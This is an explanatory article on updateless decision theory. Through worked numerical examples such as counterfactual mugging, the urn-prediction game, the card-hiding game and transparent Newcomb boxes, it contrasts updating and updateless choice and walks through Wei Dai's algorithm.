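# Updateless decision theory: acting on possibilities already ruled out

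## What does an agent stop caring about when it updates?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Decision theory, a field between philosophy and economics, studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine, or anything else that chooses) should act given what it wants and believes. On the usual view, an agent takes in its evidence and then picks the action that looks best given that evidence. An agent that follows UDT carries out the plan that looked best before any evidence came in, even when the evidence has since ruled out the situation that made the plan attractive. The two procedures usually produce the same behaviour, but they differ in certain odd cases, and people disagree sharply about what an agent should do in those.

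### Worlds, weights and policies

R. A. Briggs's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the standard framework with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walker would rather not carry it on a sunny day, but would rather carry it than get wet.

As far as the walker knows, things could be one of two ways, called possible worlds. It rains in one and stays dry in the other. Suppose that before looking out of the window, the walker gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7. These starting probabilities are the walker's prior. A utility is a number for how much the walker values an outcome. Suppose it is 10 for staying dry with free hands, 6 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet.

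The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella yields 6 in both worlds, so its expected utility is 6. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a walker who had to decide with the curtains closed should leave it behind.

Now the walker opens the curtains and sees rain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin describes two steps by which the probabilities should change. The first, zeroing, sets every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to probability zero, so the dry world goes from 0.7 to 0. The second, rescaling, multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1, which takes rain from 0.3 to 1. If the walker had split the rain into drizzle, at 0.2, and downpour, at 0.1, rescaling would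 multiply each by 1/0.3 and give two thirds and one third. Drizzle would still be twice as likely as a downpour, which seems right, because the sight of rain fits both equally well.

With the new weights, taking the umbrella is worth 1 × 6 + 0 × 6 = 6 and leaving it is worth 1 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0, so the walker takes it.

Seeing the rain doesn't change the walker's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A free-handed walk in the sun is still worth 10, but that 10 now has a weight of zero in the sum. If it were 1,000 or minus 1,000 instead, the walker who has seen the rain would do the same thing. With the curtains closed, the change would have mattered a great deal, because leaving the umbrella behind would have been worth 700 or minus 700. So an agent that updates keeps its values, and "stops caring" only in the sense that its choices no longer depend on what happens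 in the worlds it has excluded.

For the walker this is harmless, and there is a definite reason why. Call everything the agent has seen and remembers at the moment of choice its observation. A policy, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines it, is a map from observations to actions: it fixes in advance what the agent will do on seeing rain and what it will do on seeing sun. With two observations and two actions the walker has four policies, and the prior ranks them like this:

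| Policy | Utility if it rains (0.3) | Utility if it stays dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only in rain | 6 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Always take it | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Umbrella only in sun | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |

The best policy matches the choices the walker would make by updating. The top two rows, which differ only in what the walker does on seeing rain, show why. The dry world contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 to both, because nothing the walker does in the rain affects the dry world. Updating removes this 7 from both totals and scales up what is left by the same factor, which cannot change which policy is ahead.

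The trouble starts when the term does not cancel.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers mostly debate rational choice in terms of two theories, both of which update. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action that causes the best expected outcome. When a CDT agent estimates how likely a state of the world is given an action, it counts only the action's influence on that state. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability, so an action counts in favour of a state whenever the two tend to go together, whether or not one causes the other.

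Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The same difference matters when two people who think exactly alike must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An EDT agent cooperates, since its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin is cooperating, while a CDT agent refuses, since it cannot affect its twin's choice.

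CDT and EDT differ over how an action bears on the state of the world, but in the usual form of both, the agent updates on what it has observed and ranks its actions by the resulting probabilities. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the treatment of observations from the treatment of actions by describing every decision theory as a way of calculating the expected utility of following a decision rule. Some of these calculations take the current observation as given and others do not, regardless of whether they use causes or correlations. According to the essay *coherent care*, a qualified defence of UDT, CDT and EDT agents model only the situation they have already seen, while a UDT agent models the whole range of possibilities from which that situation came.

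I think much of the initial resistance to UDT comes from mistaking this for a dispute about what to believe.

Lin presents updating as a norm for degrees of belief, one of two that most Bayesians accept. Applying it to action requires a further assumption that an agent must rank its actions by its updated beliefs, which seems so natural that it usually goes unstated. Someone who sees rain and is certain of it can still ask which policy had the highest expected utility under the probabilities they assigned before looking. In the umbrella case, both methods give the same answer.

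### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, a few months before Dai set out his theory, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called *Counterfactual Mugging* on the discussion site LessWrong. It concerns an imaginary being, Omega, that can predict what people would do and is known to be completely honest.

Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and, because the coin landed tails, is asking the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do after tails even when the coin lands heads. Should the agent pay?

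Nesov adds several conditions to rule out easy reasons to pay. The agent's choice affects nothing beyond the payment itself. The deal happens once and the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot bring future rewards. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so paying might enrich a copy of the agent in a world where the coin fell the other way. To exclude this reason too, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of those worlds.

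The most important condition in Nesov's problem is that the agent has made no prior commitment to pay. It first hears of the game after the coin has landed and Omega has announced the result. An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if it ever refused Omega's request. After tails, it would pay the $100 simply to avoid losing $1,000. Without a contract or promise, the decision depends only on how the agent reasons.

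There are two ways to put a value on paying. Take dollars as the measure of utility and look at the game from before the toss, when heads and tails each have probability 0.5. A policy of paying after tails earns $10,000 in one branch and costs $100 in the other, so it is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands in either branch. Now look at the game after tails. The agent sets heads to zero and rescales tails to 1, and paying is worth

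0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −$100.

Refusing is still worth nothing, and it is now the better choice.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The walker's choice in the rain didn't affect the payoff in the dry world, but here the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. The two policies therefore have different payoffs in the heads column, so the heads term does not cancel, and dropping it changes the ranking.

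The agent needs strong evidence of tails before it turns against the policy of paying. Suppose it chose its policy after a blurred glimpse of the coin that left it 95% confident of tails. Paying would still have an expected value of 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405. That value stays positive until the probability of heads falls to 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

After tails, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because paying would lose it $100 and cause nothing good. The EDT agent cooperates with its twin because their choices are correlated, and paying is likewise strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment. But that prediction earns money only after heads, and the EDT agent gives no weight to money in a branch it has already assigned probability zero.

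Either agent would have wanted to commit to paying if it could have done so early enough. The EDT agent would want to commit at any time before it learned the result, but the CDT agent would want to only before Omega made its prediction, because only then could a commitment cause Omega to predict payment.

### Two ways to fall out with one's earlier self

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it wants to commit now to an action that it will not want to take when the time comes. An updating agent in Nesov's game is inconsistent in this way, because before the toss it wants to commit to paying if the coin lands tails, but after seeing tails it no longer wants to pay.

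The best-known form of dynamic inconsistency has a different source. Delaney (2019) notes that most people prefer €10 today to €11 tomorrow, yet most prefer €11 in a year and a day to €10 in a year. Economists and psychologists model this pattern with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. In a common version of the model, the present value of a reward is its amount divided by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.2 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple. Today's €10 is worth 10 and tomorrow's €11 is worth 11/1.2, or about 9.2, so the person prefers the €10. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about 0.135 and 0.148, so the person prefers the €11 but will switch to the €10 as the payment dates approach.

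Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), describes someone who means to save for a decent retirement but, whenever the time to save comes, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. This person has learned nothing new about pensions. Such preferences shift because the reward is getting closer, and Cheung (2024), following the economist Robert Strotz, notes that they can do so "even without any change in information or circumstances".

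Exponential discounting is a well-known formal way to prevent that kind of reversal. If each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value, the ratio between the values of €10 on one day and €11 on the next is the same however far off the two days are, so the preference never flips. Exponential discounting doesn't prevent the reversal in counterfactual mugging, which comes only from a change in the agent's information. The calculations of $4,950 and −$100 include no delay or discount rate, and a perfectly patient agent reverses just as an impatient one does.

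This makes the second kind of inconsistency harder to dismiss as a weakness. When the would-be saver spends the retirement money, the earlier self seems the better judge because it saw the whole of life in proportion. In the mugging, the later self seems to have the stronger claim, since it knows everything the earlier self knew and also how the coin landed. A judgement made with more information ordinarily replaces one made with less, but under Dai's theory the agent still acts on the earlier judgement, at a known cost of $100. When an agent learns that the coin has landed tails, must it replace its valuation of $4,950 for paying with one of −$100?

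## How does updateless decision theory compute a choice?

In Dai's procedure for choosing, observations never change the weights of possible worlds, so paying is still worth $4,950 after the coin lands tails.

### Where the theory came from

In the summer of 2009, LessWrong users were arguing about Eliezer Yudkowsky's unpublished "timeless decision theory", in which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky, who had started the site that February, kept referring to the theory but was saving the details for a PhD thesis or some other publication. A paper came out only in 2010. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he put together an alternative from ideas already circulating on the site and a few of his own. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to 13 August 2009. The name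 "updateless decision theory" came later.

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that his own theory did not handle counterfactual mugging, because an agent that has seen the coin no longer gives heads a probability of one half. Dai credited Nesov with the solution of not updating, and claimed only to have formulated it in a way that was easier to understand. Nesov didn't think the idea was especially new, and saw it as ordinary maximisation of expected utility, applied to a whole strategy instead of to one decision at a time. Gary Drescher said that his book *Good and Real* (2006) contains a similar case, in which an agent should give up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that chance has already ruled out. Dai remembered posting something similar to a mailing list in 2001, and thinking that probably nobody could reason that way in practice.

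### An algorithm that chooses its own output

Dai asks the reader to take the place of the decision algorithm inside an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives its observation as an input, X, a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y, which is its decision. It can't decide by just running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

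To compare two outputs, Y and Z, the algorithm has to compute what would follow from each. Dai starts with the effects on other programs, which he calls the computational consequences of the choice. If a program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it gets back Y or Z, and anyone who knows the rest of the program can trace what it does next.

Some programs depend on S without calling it. A program might call a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S for the same input. Similarly, someone who has worked out 17 × 23 on one pocket calculator knows what a calculator from another maker will show. If S returns Y on input X, so does S′, so the choice of Y also determines how this program runs. Dai calls this a logical consequence. The match can also be partial, since S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or might match S on some inputs and not on others. Omega's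 prediction works in this way. Omega can make it without the agent present, using a calculation whose result depends on what the agent would do.

Dai treats a universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, so it considers a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, E1, E2, E3 and so on, that records everything that happens when the program runs. A utility function assigns a number to every combination of histories.

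The remaining part is what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes a possible output and estimates how the histories would go if S returned it. The algorithm tries each possible output in turn, works out the expected utility, and returns the output that scores highest. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the calculation as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

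where the sum runs over every possible combination of histories E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have those histories if S returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

One of Dai's readers asked how the choice of output could affect the sum when the output isn't an input to the utility function. The choice affects the sum through M, which gives each candidate output its own probability distribution over histories. The utility function is the same for every output.

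The computation depends heavily on M, which Dai left as a black box because nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent has not yet worked out. He also described the search through every output as a simplification, and the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder. McAllister adds that M does not need the full source code of the world-programs, only enough information about them to estimate how they respond to what S does.

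### Why no world goes to zero

Suppose that what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. Each program then has its own weight, w, and its own utility, u, and returning Y is worth

w1 × u1(Y) + w2 × u2(Y) + w3 × u3(Y) + …

Suppose also that P3 never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return for X. Then u3(Y) is the same for every Y, so the third term cancels, just as the dry world did for the walker who saw rain. S can ignore P3 without setting its weight to zero or rescaling the other weights.

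An updating agent leaves out any world that conflicts with its observation, while Dai's algorithm leaves out any world that doesn't depend on its output. Both leave out the walker's dry world, but only the updating agent leaves out the heads branch of Omega's game.

Another reader asked about evidence that shifts the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose the walker has no window, only a forecast that announces rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The prior is still 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather. The input "forecast says rain" then reaches S in a wet world with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and in a dry world with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Over those cases, taking the umbrella contributes

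0.24 × 6 + 0.14 × 6 = 2.28,

while leaving it contributes

0.24 × 0 + 0.14 × 10 = 1.40.

A walker who updates on the forecast would divide both numbers by 0.38, the total probability of that forecast, and get 6 and about 3.7, which leaves their order unchanged. Even without updating, the calculation reflects the forecast's reliability, because S receives this input more often in wet worlds than in dry ones.

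### The program for counterfactual mugging

Dai illustrated the design with a few lines of Python. With the coin swapped to match Nesov's puzzle, and some of the names changed, the program reads:

```python
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
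    return balance
```

The first line defines a world-program, P, that takes the result of the coin toss. The second gives the agent $100 that it can hand over. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails", which stands for everything the agent has seen by the time Omega makes its request. If S returns "pay", the balance drops by $100.

If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "tails", rather than running S directly. If the prediction is "pay", the balance rises by $10,000.

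So the same expression, S on the input "tails", matters in both halves of the program. Suppose the prediction is always right. Changing what S returns for "tails" then changes both final balances:

| What S returns for "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The two averages differ by $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation. S already has the input "tails" when it makes this comparison, so the result of the coin toss is not uncertain. It still includes the heads branch because the final balance there depends on the output it is about to return.

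Most of the difficulty is in the prediction function, which Dai did not write out. S has to examine that function and work out that its result depends on S. To make this easier, one reader suggested marking the prediction in the program as an "oracle", a sealed component that always returns the agent's future output. The agent could then replace the oracle with each possible answer, simulate the rest of the program, and choose the answer with the best result. The reader argued that without such a marker no algorithm could reliably find the right places in an arbitrary program, since Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what programs do. Dai accepted the theorem but rejected the proposed marker, replying that an AI can't avoid making judgements about other programs and so has to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers. If a human marks the places in advance, the human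 may already have solved most of the problem that the decision theory was meant to solve.

That seems right, so the example shows only what S should return once somebody has described the situation correctly, including the fact that Omega's calculation tracks S. It doesn't show how an agent that met Omega would arrive at that description.

The list of programs can also include worlds in which nobody asks the agent for anything. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, that never makes a request but pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the weight of No-mega's world and 1 − *p* the weight of Omega's game. The policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An updating agent that has met Omega would give No-mega's world no weight.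 Dai's algorithm keeps that world in the sum at weight *p*, because its payout depends on what S would return to Omega.

### One term of difference

People now call the version of the theory in Dai's first post UDT 1.0. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject, sets it beside evidential decision theory, which is the closest updating theory. Let *o* be the observation, *a* a possible action and *w* a possible world, and let S(*o*) = *a* mean that the agent's algorithm returns *a* when it observes *o*. The two rules then differ as follows:

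- **EDT:** choose the *a* that maximises Σ Pr(*w* | *o*, S(*o*) = *a*) × U(*w*)
- **UDT 1.0:** choose the *a* that maximises Σ Pr(*w* | S(*o*) = *a*) × U(*w*)

The vertical bar means "given that". EDT takes as given both that *o* has occurred and that the algorithm responds to *o* with *a*. UDT 1.0 changes only one thing: it drops the lone *o*, so only the response is taken as given. In counterfactual mugging, including *o* as a condition gives every heads world a probability of zero. Without it, heads and tails each keep their prior probability of one half.

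A UDT agent uses what it sees, because the observation in S(*o*) determines which response the agent is choosing. A UDT walker who sees rain is choosing only the response to rain, and so takes the umbrella, whereas one who never opened the curtains would have to make a single choice for both kinds of weather. *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on turning the theory into a practical algorithm, describes observations as the means by which an agent locates itself among the possibilities. The agent must still take the other possibilities into account when it chooses.

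UDT 1.0 varies only the agent's response to its current observation and uses M to estimate how the agent would respond to any other observation. That estimate makes no difference for the walker, but it matters in other cases, so Dai later moved to UDT 1.1, where the agent chooses all its responses together.

There is also some disagreement about how to read the vertical bar. Dai's post refers to the consequences of S returning Y, which an agent might calculate by drawing a causal graph, changing the output of S, and following the arrows. Nate Soares helped develop a related theory, functional decision theory, along those lines. The wiki entry cites him as saying that Dai does not endorse that approach and hopes for one that uses ordinary conditional probability, applied to logical facts as well as physical ones. In counterfactual mugging, both readings give the same numbers as long as Omega's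 prediction depends on S.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

Omega can sometimes be wrong. Dai says only that choosing to pay must make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and the payoffs determine how large that margin must be.

Let *q* be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and suppose it is the same for agents that would pay and agents that would refuse. An agent that pays after tails receives the $10,000 after heads with probability *q*, so its policy is worth

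0.5 × *q* × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100.

An agent that refuses receives the $10,000 only when Omega wrongly predicts that it would pay, so its policy is worth

0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 10,000.

Subtracting the second value from the first gives

0.5 × [(2*q* − 1) × 10,000 − 100].

Paying is better when (2*q* − 1) × 10,000 exceeds 100, which means when *q* exceeds 0.505.

| Accuracy *q* | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|
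| 0.500 | −$50 |
| 0.505 | $0 |
| 0.600 | $950 |
| 0.900 | $3,950 |
| 0.999 | $4,940 |
| 1.000 | $4,950 |

Omega needs to do only slightly better than guessing because the reward is a hundred times the cost. *UDT1.01* uses stakes of $10 and $100, so paying requires an accuracy above 0.55. The Omega in that post is right more than a thousand times for every time it is wrong, so its accuracy is well above both thresholds.

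The assumption that *q* is the same for both kinds of agent is important. If 90% of people would refuse to pay, a predictor that always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time, but nobody has a reason to pay, because its prediction doesn't depend on what they would do. Paying is worthwhile only if Omega is sufficiently more likely to predict payment for an agent who would pay than for one who would refuse. With Nesov's payoffs, the difference between those probabilities must exceed 100/10,000, or one percentage point, and for the predictor that always predicts refusal it is zero.

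An updating agent refuses after tails however accurate Omega is.

### Probabilities, or degrees of caring

Dai's first post is framed mostly in terms of preferences, although the weights on worlds can so far be treated as probabilities. S has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over how they all run. These preferences can be written as probabilities over programs, with a utility for each program's run, when what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another.

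The sum doesn't determine which description is correct, because it uses only the product of each weight and utility. Suppose one agent gives heads and tails a weight of 0.5 each and values every dollar equally. Another gives heads 0.25 and tails 0.75, but values a dollar twice as much as the first agent does after heads and two thirds as much after tails. For both agents, the $10,000 adds 5,000 to the total and the $100 subtracts 50. They will make the same choice about Omega at any stakes.

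Four months later, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considered four things the weights might mean. If only one possible world is real, the weights may express beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, the weights may express beliefs about which of them the agent is in, or measure how much the agent cares about each. Worlds may also be real to different degrees, with the weights measuring how real each one is.

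Dai thought that all of these readings suffer from arbitrariness. A prior should express complete ignorance, since the agent has not observed anything yet, but any definite prior seems to contain some information. His example is a prior that treats the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealised all-purpose computer, running on random input. There are many such machines, and it is unclear where the information used to pick one would come from. Dai leaned towards the caring reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, whereas an arbitrary belief looks like a mistake. He admitted that this might only add to the hard problems about values.

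On the caring reading, the weight of heads measures how much the agent cares about what happens in the heads world. Seeing tails tells the agent that it is in the tails world, but it isn't obvious why that should make it care less about the heads world. Lowering the weight of heads to zero, which seems natural if the weight is a belief, changes the agent's values on this reading. Dai accordingly described updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

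One reader objected that if the weights on possible worlds reflect only how much a person cares about each one, a person might as well care only about worlds in which everything goes well. The reply was that people don't have such preferences. If someone became convinced that all possible worlds are real and still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, they already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about worlds arranged to suit them. The reader granted that this was a good point but wasn't fully persuaded, because his past attempts at wishful thinking had failed, and he took that as evidence about the kind of world he would go on living in.

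The reply shows that the caring reading need not lead to wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to have one set of weights rather than another. If weights are values, it can't. The question was still open on LessWrong in 2022, when another user wrote in *What does probability really mean* that many people seemed to prefer the caring reading, but had reservations about it.

If all possible worlds are real, paying the $100 after tails helps to secure $10,000 in another real world that the agent cares about. If only one world is real and the coin landed tails in it, nobody receives the $10,000. S returns "pay" under either reading.

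## When does an updateless agent act differently from one that updates?

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its policy can assign a different action to every observation. It just doesn't use the observation to re-evaluate the policy. In most everyday problems this has no effect on its behaviour. Each action in those problems affects only the outcomes that follow its own observation, so choosing the best action for each observation also maximizes the policy's expected utility, which is a sum over all of them.

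### The condition for agreement

Take a problem in which the agent makes one observation and then acts. Let P(*o*) be the prior probability of observation *o*, and let π(*o*) be the action that policy π assigns to it. Sort the possible worlds into groups according to what the agent observes in them. The prior expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(*o*) × V(*o*, π),

where the sum runs over all observations, and V(*o*, π) is the average utility that an agent with policy π gets in the worlds where it observes *o*.

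Now make two assumptions. The probability of each observation is the same whatever the agent's policy, and the payoff after an observation depends only on the action the agent takes there. What the agent would have done after some other observation makes no difference. V(*o*, π) then reduces to V(*o*, π(*o*)), and the sum becomes

EU(π) = P(*o*1) × V(*o*1, π(*o*1)) + P(*o*2) × V(*o*2, π(*o*2)) + …

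Each action now appears in only one term. If the walker with the umbrella responds differently to rain, only the rain term changes. The agent can therefore maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Within a term, P(*o*) is a positive number that multiplies every action's value equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The best action is the one with the highest V(*o*, *a*), the expected utility of action *a* under the probabilities the agent would have after zeroing and rescaling, so an updating agent chooses the same action.

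*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents have no reason to modify themselves, gives a slightly looser version of the condition. It splits prior expected utility into branches, one for each observation. If UDT's choice in a branch has a negligible effect on the value of the other branches and on the probability of any branch, UDT acts in that branch as if it had updated. The effect need not be zero, because the two kinds of agent only need to rank the actions in the same order. If the best action in the rain is ahead by 6 units of utility, an effect of 0.1 on the dry branch won't change the choice.

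Having to make many decisions in a row doesn't by itself make the two kinds of agent act differently. AlephNeil (2010), a LessWrong user, points out in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that if the agent earns some utility at each move and its total utility is the sum, each situation it can face is a separate problem. Even when the amounts don't add up this way, an agent that never forgets anything can start from the last move and work backwards, updating in the usual way.

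Economists treat this agreement as a reason to update. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency, or keeping to the choices one planned beforehand, the primary justification for Bayesian updating. The common practice of treating a series of decisions as one choice made at the start also relies on dynamic consistency. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms and proves how the two relate to dynamic consistency.

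On this account, an agent should update because doing so carries out the best plan. This justification fails if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, because updating may then not carry out the best plan. Someone could still defend updating on other grounds, for instance that only outcomes that can still happen should matter.

### Predicting balls from an urn

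Dai included an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to show that his algorithm can reproduce Bayesian reasoning without updating. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. A program draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours so far and states a probability, *p*, that the next ball is red. If the ball is red, the agent's score changes by the base-2 logarithm of *p*, and if it is white, by the logarithm of 1 − *p*. A confident correct prediction loses almost nothing, a prediction of 0.5 always loses one point, and a confident wrong prediction loses many points. The agent wants the highest total over the ten draws.

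The possible worlds here are the orders in which the balls can come out, all with equal weight. Consider what the agent should say after seeing two red balls. The worlds that begin with red, red, red have a combined weight of 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 3/36, and those that begin with red, red, white have a weight of 5/10 × 4/9 × 5/8 = 5/36. The agent's prediction after two reds therefore contributes

3/36 × log *p* + 5/36 × log(1 − *p*)

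to its prior expected score. This prediction appears nowhere else in the sum, because it affects neither the balls nor the score for any other prediction.

An expression of the form *a* log *p* + *b* log(1 − *p*), with *a* and *b* positive, is highest when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 3/8. An updating agent would also give 3/8, because three of the eight remaining balls are red. Dividing *a* by *a* + *b* is the rescaling step of Bayesian updating, but here it comes from solving a maximisation problem.

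In the sample run that Dai printed, the predictions start at 0.5, fall to 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, and reach zero once all five red balls are out. The final score is −7.98. The best policy gets this score whatever order the colours come out in, because the ten scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that the agent's predictions gave to the whole sequence. All 252 possible sequences are equally likely, and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98.

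An agent that really ignored its evidence could do no better than to say 0.5 every time, for a total of −10.

Dai suggests two ways for the algorithm to find the best policy, neither of which uses Bayes' rule. It could deduce that the right prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. It could also generate many random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best.

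### The card game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a game that violates the condition. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low. She can show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states his probability, *p*, that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is Low.

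Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High. If he thinks the card is High with probability *r*, his expected loss is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², which is smallest when he states *p* = *r*, so he has a reason to be honest. The two play only once. Bob sits in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

Suppose Alice sees a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows, so an updating agent shows it. But if Alice would show a Low card, Bob can conclude that a hidden card is High. She therefore loses a full dollar whenever she gets a High card, even if she hides it.

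| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1.00 | 50¢ |
| Show both | $0 | $1.00 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1.00 | 50¢ |
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice hides both cards, Bob learns nothing and says one half, which costs her 25¢ each time. Under every other policy in the table, Bob learns exactly which card she has. Partial secrecy gives a result in between. If Alice showed half of her Low cards at random, a hidden card would be High with probability 2/3, and she would lose about 33¢ on average. Her loss grows with the square of *p*, so she loses more when Bob becomes more confident of High than she saves when he becomes more confident of Low.

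Hiding a High card costs Alice 25¢ if she would also hide a Low one and $1 if she wouldn't. An updating agent with a Low card ignores this difference because it knows the card isn't High, so it shows the card and saves 25¢. An updateless agent still gives each card its prior probability of one half. A policy of showing Low cards would save it 25¢ when the card is Low but cost it an extra 75¢ when the card is High, so it hides the Low card and accepts a loss it could have avoided.

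Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, where the agent also accepts a loss in one branch to gain in another. But the card game involves nothing supernatural. Someone who says "no comment" only when the truth is embarrassing reveals that it is embarrassing, just as Alice reveals that her card is High if she hides only High cards. Saying "no comment" when the truth is harmless too solves the problem, as hiding Low cards does for Alice.

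Now suppose that Bob knows nothing about how Alice reasons and treats every hidden card as equally likely to be High or Low. The game is otherwise the same, but his guess no longer depends on her policy. Hiding a High card therefore costs 25¢ whatever Alice would do with a Low one, so the condition for agreement holds again. Both kinds of agent show Low and hide High, for an average loss of 12.5¢.

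### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can no longer affect what is in them.

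If the large box is transparent too, the agent sees what is in it before choosing. EDT then agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes, because the agent already knows what the large box contains, and taking the small box as well adds $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty.

This description is incomplete for a calculation from the prior. The agent can now see either a full or an empty large box and might respond differently to each, so the predictor has to examine a particular response. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* names the four possible policies and works through several tests the predictor could run. A one-boxer always takes only the large box, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes only the large box if it is full and both if it is empty. A rebel takes both if the large box is full and only the large box if it is empty.

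In one version of the problem, the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fills it if the agent would leave the small box behind. In another, it asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, and again fills it if the agent would leave the small box behind. With a perfect predictor, the winnings are as follows:

| Policy | Predictor checks the response to a full box | Predictor checks the response to an empty box |
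|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |

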